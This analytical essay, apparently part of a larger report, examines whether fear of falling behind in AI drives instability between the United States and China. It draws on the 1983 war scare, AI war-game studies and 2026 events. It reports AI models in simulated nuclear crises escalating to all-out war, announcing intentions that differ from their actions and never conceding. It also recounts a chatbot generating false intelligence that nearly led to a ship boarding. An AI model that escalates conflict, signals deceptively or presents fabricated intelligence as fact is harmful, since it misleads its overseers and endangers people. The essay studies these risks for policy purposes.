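In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began watching for signs of an attack under Operation RYaN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Officers in Western capitals were ordered to count the lit windows of government buildings at night and to look for unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe in the danger. They reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

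The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet strength with American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence work, described it in a secret 1990 report that the government released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 military, political and economic factors and fixed American strength at 100. Soviet officials considered their country safe at 60 or above and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

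This is an unusually direct record of a government measuring its own decline. The KGB expected the widening gap to tempt the United States to attack. It was not looking for the best moment for a Soviet attack before the score fell further. In Schelling's terms, decline had raised the Soviet estimate of p, so fear of eclipse can increase fear of surprise attack even in a state that does not want to start a war.

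Events in 1983 added to the tension. In March President Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

On 26 September a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles in flight, apparently because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, stopped the emergency from going further by telling his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the warning partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

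From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to the advisory board, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and some aircraft stood ready to carry out nuclear strikes. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be, so it was partly luck that the two sides did not start reacting to each other.

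Several historians doubt that the danger was great. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses archives from the Soviet Union's former allies to argue that Operation RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983 and could not have guided a decision to attack. Soviet intelligence had watched NATO hold similar exercises and recognized this one as an exercise. Mark Kramer found no sign that the Soviet leadership discussed an imminent American attack that November. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect war soon and that much of their public alarm was propaganda.

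Gordievsky's evidence and the computer model give good reason to think that the KGB took the danger of an American first strike seriously, but much less reason to think that Soviet leaders came close to striking first. The air force alert is harder to dismiss, though a cautious military might well prepare its aircraft while a rival rehearses nuclear war nearby.

The Soviet Union later used automation to reduce the pressure on its leaders. Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s, could send launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders could wait out a doubtful warning without losing the ability to retaliate. So automation does not always shorten decision time, although Perimeter could also have malfunctioned.

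### Experts facing automated forces

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a randomised test of whether a rival's use of AI makes people escalate. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of experience in national security played a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. All received the same account of the crisis and the military balance. Some also learned how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and intelligence services, while the others learned that this was unknown.

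In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military moves. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and nobody relied on military measures alone. Players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities talked more about using diplomacy to find out. They wanted extra reconnaissance flights for early warning, but worried that an automated system might classify the flights as preparations for an attack.

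This is some evidence against the idea that AI makes crises unstable by itself, but the test could have missed a large effect. With 14 or 15 players in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about as large as the one between 25 and 75 percent. The players also had time to talk, and nothing in their briefing suggested that the rival was about to gain a permanent lead. CSIS still expects gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

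In a game from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, an AI-enabled weapon system malfunctions during a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Such an accident could happen without either side fearing eclipse, but it would still put China under pressure to decide quickly whether the Americans had made a mistake. A government that had attacked on purpose would also have good reason to call the attack a mistake. More than 100 national security experts played the American side, so the game is better evidence of how Americans would handle the accident than of whether Chinese leaders would believe their explanation.

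In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave human experts and AI models the same crisis scenario. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but chose different specific actions. They also gave much the same advice whether the researchers described the imaginary advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

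### Crises played by AI models

AI models can play far more war games than busy officials can. In an early study of this kind, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. A larger study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. The companies that make these models have since released stronger ones.

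The models played 21 games. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither model was shown the other's choice in advance. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale hidden from the models, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and only that model was told.

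Nine games had no deadline, and the scenario set a time limit in the other 12. The two kinds of game went very differently for one model.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2, wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, median peak escalation | About 850 | About 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. All three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two a simulated accident turned a severe but more limited choice by GPT-5.2 into total war.

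The models went through the same steps in every turn, so the deadlines did not give them less time to think, and the result does not directly show that shortened decision time makes escalation more likely. A deadline changed when a loss would become final, which more closely resembles a rival's lead that is about to become permanent. GPT-5.2 took much greater risks when defeat was near and irreversible, which fits the claim that fear of eclipse drives instability fairly well. However, as in Intelligence Rising, the end of the game also removed any later punishment for recklessness.

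Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios' other details. The games with deadlines involved a fight over resources, a military standoff, the survival of a regime and fear of a first strike. Several of these would alarm a leader even without a time limit. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a split in its wins at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

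The scenarios about a rising and a declining power, which come closest to fear of eclipse, had no deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games of this kind without going above 450, so decline without a time limit did not lead it to extreme escalation. Other models were more aggressive in these games, and in every one Payne found reasoning about acting before the balance shifted. But the rising power's instructions included the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude repeated when explaining its moves, so the instructions supplied part of the motive that the game was supposed to reveal.

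Fear of surprise attack had no consistent effect either. In one game about a possible first strike, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and chose to de-escalate. No model made even a small concession in any of the 21 games. When a model took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or a strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Soviet and American leaders made concessions to end the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the models never used an option that has mattered in real crises.

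Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result from a similar game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, both played by AI models. In the first, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided war without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

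Red's new weapons are the detail most relevant to technological eclipse, because they shifted the balance against Blue without provoking an attack. But the shift was small and already complete, so Blue had nothing to gain by acting early.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about backing down. Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves. League and Dawson say they did too few runs to decide between these explanations. Their players also described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, which might explain some of the difference between their results and Payne's.

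They propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have set goals and whether they choose from a menu. Running the same model many times would not remove its biases, if it has any, so researchers would also have to compare it with other models and with people. Some models may not be reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. A model playing through a nuclear crisis might repeat Cold War strategy because its training data contains so much of it.

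These simulations are therefore weak evidence about how frightened leaders behave. They matter more as tests of software that might one day advise those leaders. GPT-5.2 would have looked very cautious if it had been tested only without deadlines.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the events.

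*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot apparently combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

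The incident mainly illustrates machines producing reports faster than people check them. Nobody involved is known to have thought that China was about to attack or to gain a permanent lead in AI. The American forces wanted to stop a cargo during a war over a nuclear programme. As Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the incident happened under direct human supervision and involved no rogue AI. Someone needed to read the original intelligence sooner, and evidence that China's lead would be brief, or that American missiles could survive an attack, would have made no difference.

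Faster writing can let more errors through even if AI makes mistakes no more often than people do. Suppose analysts write 100 reports a week, two of them seriously wrong, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the bad ones. On average, 0.2 bad reports a week get through. If AI lets the analysts write 400 reports a week with the same error rate, but reviewers can still check only 100, six bad reports go unchecked and the total that gets through rises to 6.2, which is 31 times as many.

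The polished format adds to the problem because it gives readers less reason to ask for a check. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information even if AI has no part in the decision to launch. A month before CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that enemies could use simple AI tools to deceive, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In the case of the Chinese ship, the false information came from one of the command's own analysts.

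Fear of falling behind may still have contributed indirectly. CNN's story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reports officials' view that the United States must not fall behind in military AI, in case it has to fight China. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to its use. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. If competition with China led officials to put chatbots into service before agreeing on how to check their answers, it made a hasty decision more likely.

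That chain is plausible but unproven. The published accounts do not show that the analyst had the chatbot because of Hegseth's strategy, or that an earlier rule would have required a check. Armed forces also want AI because it saves work and helps them choose targets faster, and they would want those benefits even without a Chinese rival. The officials' worry about a future war does not amount to fear of eclipse.

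People have made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, and an inspection in a Saudi port, with American experts present, found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. This precedent suggests that boarding the ship in 2026 might have caused a diplomatic crisis rather than a war, though armed troops boarding during a war would have been riskier than an inspection China had agreed to. The delay in 1993 also helped, because it gave the two governments weeks to arrange the inspection.

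Three US senators have demanded investigations into reported failures of AI in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Investigators could find out whether anyone dropped or postponed a check in order to introduce AI sooner, and whether competition with China was the reason.

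## What states competing in AI have said and done

The conduct of the American and Chinese governments since 2022 is as hard to explain as the false report about the Chinese ship. Officials have said much about what they fear, but it is unclear whether those fears led them to act as they did or whether they would have done the same things anyway.

The United States has led in AI throughout this period, with Chinese models some months behind. American officials have therefore mostly feared losing that lead, while Chinese officials have had more reason to fear never catching up.

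### Beliefs in Washington

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies as basic as advanced chips. Instead, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible", an aim that requires the government to treat any progress by its rival as a loss.

According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Sullivan was already thinking about AGI in 2022, when he began a classified planning process. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese moves against each other. He has not revealed how the exercises ended. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead but did not want to give up safety to get it. He later told the magazine that he took the danger of losing control of AI very seriously, and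 that winning the race would be pointless if the technology then worked against people.

In 2024 a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" to reach AGI, but it could only advise, and no president has publicly set up such a programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI and government data.

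American officials have also been vague about what they would lose by coming second, so their stated worry is less specific than fear of eclipse. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes how a general worry about misuse of advanced AI became a worry that China in particular might gain "unspecified advantages" if it reached AGI first. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

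The Trump administration's language sometimes comes close to expressing a fear of eclipse. In the foreword to his July 2025 AI action plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, his AI adviser, had said that no American should accept a world in which China could outcompete the United States. But Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". The plan did not mention AGI. Without an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months is unlikely to become permanent, so these officials probably feared a more ordinary loss of markets and military strength.

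In September 2026 Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. That sounds like a belief in a winner-takes-all race, but he also insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to lead, and a president who expects to win has little reason to gamble. The same month he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In November he told reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. These statements are weak evidence of what Trump privately expects, since politicians rarely admit in public that they may be losing.

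### Beliefs in Beijing

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its more recent plans focus on adoption. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet those targets without building the world's most capable model.

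In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He would be unlikely to complain that too many provinces were investing in AI if he thought China had only a year or two to escape permanent inferiority. But he was worried about waste, and might still want a few strong centres to move as fast as possible.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story,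 and others may be exaggerating it because they benefit from it.

Technology companies do much of the lobbying. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for less regulation. OpenAI would have gained from less regulation whatever China was doing, much as the American Air Force gained from the missile gap. But its claim had some basis, because DeepSeek had come closer to the leading American models than officials expected.

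There is some evidence that China wants more than widespread adoption of AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and in the same sentence to guard against the risks. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the industry's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek has been trying to build AGI since its founding. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach and found some truth in each. It judges that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and might never be, the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley.

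Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to let companies give away progress towards it. But a country that is behind has less to lose by being open, and China might become more secretive if it caught up.

A secret Chinese state programme could exist, since speeches and published plans would not necessarily reveal it, but it would need a large share of China's scarce AI chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that even without such a programme, Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race if they become convinced that the Americans are racing.

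### Export controls and countermeasures

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. This is the clearest case since 2022 of a government acting on a stated belief about a technological lead. Its official reasons were that China could use the chips for surveillance and for weapons, including nuclear ones. It announced the restrictions more than a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field were discussing AGI.

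Export controls slow a rival openly and without force, so they do not fit any of the four responses. They still matter to the claim because they could frighten the target country. The table lists some of the main American measures and China's countermeasures.

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Restricts AI chips and chipmaking machines | Complains to the World Trade Organization |
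| 2023 | Extends the restrictions to more chips | Bars chips made by the American firm Micron from critical infrastructure, and requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists about 140 more companies and other organisations | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| Autumn 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announces very broad controls on rare earths |

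Foreign Affairs calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan. The speed of some exchanges supports this view. In December 2024, China announced its ban one day after the American measures.

The events of autumn 2025 give less support to the idea that fear of technological eclipse drives instability. China's rare earth controls endangered factories worldwide, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff in response. Three weeks after China's announcement, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year. Each side had shown that it could hurt the other quickly, which gave both a reason to stop. Stopping was also easy because a government can withdraw a trade restriction, unlike a missile strike.

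American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration dropped in May. The Trump administration also stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April and allowed sales again in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much better H200 if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues see this loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race. Sacks and other supporters of chip sales argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That makes sense in a long commercial competition, but it would be a strange way to treat a rival that might soon gain permanent mastery.

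China's reaction does not suggest desperation either. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips and questioned Nvidia about "back doors" that might let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia denied there were any. A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably have taken every chip it could get. China seems to have cared more about becoming independent of American suppliers, which would take much longer.

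### Acceleration

The American government has removed safety rules and given competition with China as a reason, which fits even the strict definition of acceleration. On the day he took office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A few weeks later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, again citing the race with adversaries.

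Alarm about China was not the only cause of deregulation. Trump revoked Biden's order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal it the previous July. According to TIME, technology investors with influence in the new administration had long disliked Biden's rules, and many thought that talk of existential risk was an excuse for censorship. DeepSeek's success then strengthened their case. Fear of China probably helped advocates of deregulation win the argument, but many of them would have wanted the same policy even if China had been far behind.

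Companies have done far more than governments to speed up AI. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the largest American technology firms will spend about US$670 billion on computing in 2026, roughly 2 percent of American national output. Congress provided about US$53 billion for the American chip industry in 2022, mostly over five years. China's largest state chip fund, set up in 2024, has about US$47 billion. The American companies' estimated spending for one year is more than six times the two government programmes combined.

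This spending counts as acceleration in the strict sense only if the companies neglect safety to keep it up. They also have an obvious commercial motive. To blame the haste on rivalry between states, one would have to show that the companies would slow down if China stopped competing, even though they would still be competing with one another.

### Sabotage

No government has admitted sabotaging a rival's AI programme since 2022, and there is no publicly confirmed case of one doing so. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. This is the best-known confirmed sabotage of AI development. No state was involved, but the case suggests that an intelligence service with one person in the right job could do considerable damage.

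There is much better evidence of theft than of sabotage. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American models on a large scale through distillation. Theft does not count as sabotage, though, because it leaves the rival's programme undamaged.

An American report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that if China thought the United States was about to develop superintelligence, it would go beyond espionage, putting data centres out of action and then holding up the parts needed to repair them. The first sign would be unexplained delays in deliveries of generators and transformers from China. But an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres will run short of transformers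 anyway, so a frightened American official could mistake an ordinary backlog for sabotage.

There may be no confirmed cases because governments are not frightened enough to sabotage each other, or because they fear retaliation. They may be waiting until a rival gets closer to AGI, as one would expect under MAIM. They may also have sabotaged a rival already without being detected. Stuxnet operated in Iran for at least a year before outsiders discovered it, and a model that trains badly is much less suspicious than a centrifuge that breaks.

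### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, a day after the war on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud computing company. The damage shut down two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates cloud region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it interrupted banking and payments.

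Iran's stated reasons for striking data centres were their support for American operations and retaliation, and did not include the American lead in AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian state media justified the first strikes by pointing to the data centres' support for American military and intelligence operations. On 31 March Iran threatened a long list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and the next day it hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian force responsible, described that attack as a response to the killing of Iranians and said they had also struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai. In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure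 in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Amazon's public status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

Governments can hide their motives, but the circumstances of Iran's strikes on data centres also count against fear of eclipse as the motive. Iran was decades away from competing for the lead in AI and had never attacked a data centre over that lead in peacetime. The first strikes came one day into a war for the regime's survival. The sites ran software for banks and delivery companies, and destroying them would not have delayed the next American model. Iran would almost certainly have attacked them even if it had expected the American lead in AI to disappear within a year.

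Iran may have struck Amazon's cloud facilities in Bahrain and the UAE to disrupt AI that the American military was already using, as it might attack an airfield. The military runs an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

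The strikes show that a state at war will treat data centres as legitimate and fairly easy targets. China and the United States might do the same in a war over Taiwan, for similarly ordinary reasons. The strikes are weaker evidence about peacetime. Iran hit buildings in small neighbouring countries, whereas most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which gives them some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks", according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

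### The CNAS study on Chinese data centres

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to keep it from growing stronger. The closest public example is a proposal to consider such an attack. On 27 August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official under President Obama. The paper considers what the United States might do if China had reached AGI first or were about to.

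Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes, who writes that the country that is behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by cyberattack or by physically infiltrating its facilities, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He adds that ordinary bombs can destroy data centres. He also discusses preventive strikes before China has AGI, for which the government would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

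The study recommends that the government "conduct a scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene, although some headlines made it sound like a call for bombing. Stokes also recommends talking to China about AGI. The study advises preparing to steal technological secrets, which would be a far less dangerous response to a Chinese lead than a strike, if American spies could manage it. Stokes doubts that they are ready, because it has been decades since American intelligence organised itself to collect such secrets.

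The study also contains good arguments against a strike. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, and argues that it might arrive gradually and unseen. If he is right, a president could be asked to risk nuclear war over an advantage that might never appear, and nobody could say with confidence when the moment had come. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres for what China might do with them in future.

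The American government planned to bomb China's nuclear sites in the 1960s but held back, so official planning for an attack would not mean that one was likely. An exercise on AI could be similarly sobering. It could also persuade Chinese officials that the United States was preparing to attack, which would give them a reason to protect and hide their AI programme. Americans would then find it harder to tell how advanced the programme was.

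Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they say leaders might take the risk, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. No such explosion had happened by December 2026, so the lack of attacks is poor evidence of how leaders would respond to one.

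### Shortened decision time

Nobody has shown that fear of technological eclipse hurried a leader's decision in a crisis during these years. The best-known hasty decision involving AI nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026, and unchecked software is enough to explain it.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi took one small step to protect decision time by agreeing that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to such a rule, since automated launch decisions might appeal most to a weak state that is losing ground. If they are right, fear of eclipse could lead a government to build a command system that shortens decision time, years before any crisis. Outsiders would probably not find out, because governments keep the details of these systems secret.

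### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China have continued to discuss AI, though one would expect little such diplomacy if fear of eclipse dominated policy in both capitals. Their officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The agreement on nuclear weapons followed six months later. In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The two sides planned the next round for Washington in September. Stokes expected no breakthrough there and thought the best realistic outcome was that both sides would find the talks constructive.

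A government gives up very little by talking and could still race as fast as it can. The Soviet Union and the United States negotiated about nuclear weapons through much of their arms race. The meetings are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that frightened governments abandon diplomacy, but they do not show that either government has slowed down.

### The White House accord

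Trump and a group of technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains, under an executive order issued the same day, federal agencies must call all AI "Super Intelligence". In December Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

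This is a real change for an administration that began by revoking Biden's order on safety tests. It also came when AI was improving faster than before, which on the simplest version of the claim should have made the government less cautious. Officials may have begun to worry more about AI itself, or they may have wanted to be seen to act because voters had. But in November Trump still told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

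No one has yet had to choose between safety and speed under the accord, because a company can hire an auditor without delaying a model. That choice would arise if an auditor found a serious fault in the best American model when a Chinese company was about to release a better one.

### Proposals to pace development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for slower AI development. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained how it might work. The Next Web reports that they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

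They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to cooperate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could comply with a limit on text prediction and still make its models more powerful through other kinds of training. An agreement between countries would face the same difficulty, with less trust between them.

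Company leaders made these proposals, and no government has adopted them. A leading firm may sincerely fear losing control of its models and also stand to gain from rules that stop others from overtaking it. Still, people who expect AI to become extremely powerful very soon are asking to go slower, so that expectation does not always lead to haste.

Anthropic calls for caution but also takes a hard line on China. It argues that only a shortage of computing power keeps China's excellent researchers from catching up, and that Washington should urgently close the loopholes in its export controls and stop distillation. The two positions are consistent if a country can use part of its lead to gain time for safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that a healthy American lead could be partly "cashed in" for that purpose.

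Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would stay behind without attacking and the American government would use the time for safety. The accord makes the assumption about the American government slightly more plausible than it was in 2025. Whether China would accept staying behind depends on what its leaders think the United States would do with its lead after the safety work, and tighter export controls are unlikely to reassure them. China might also treat an American pause as its chance to overtake, like the laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues.
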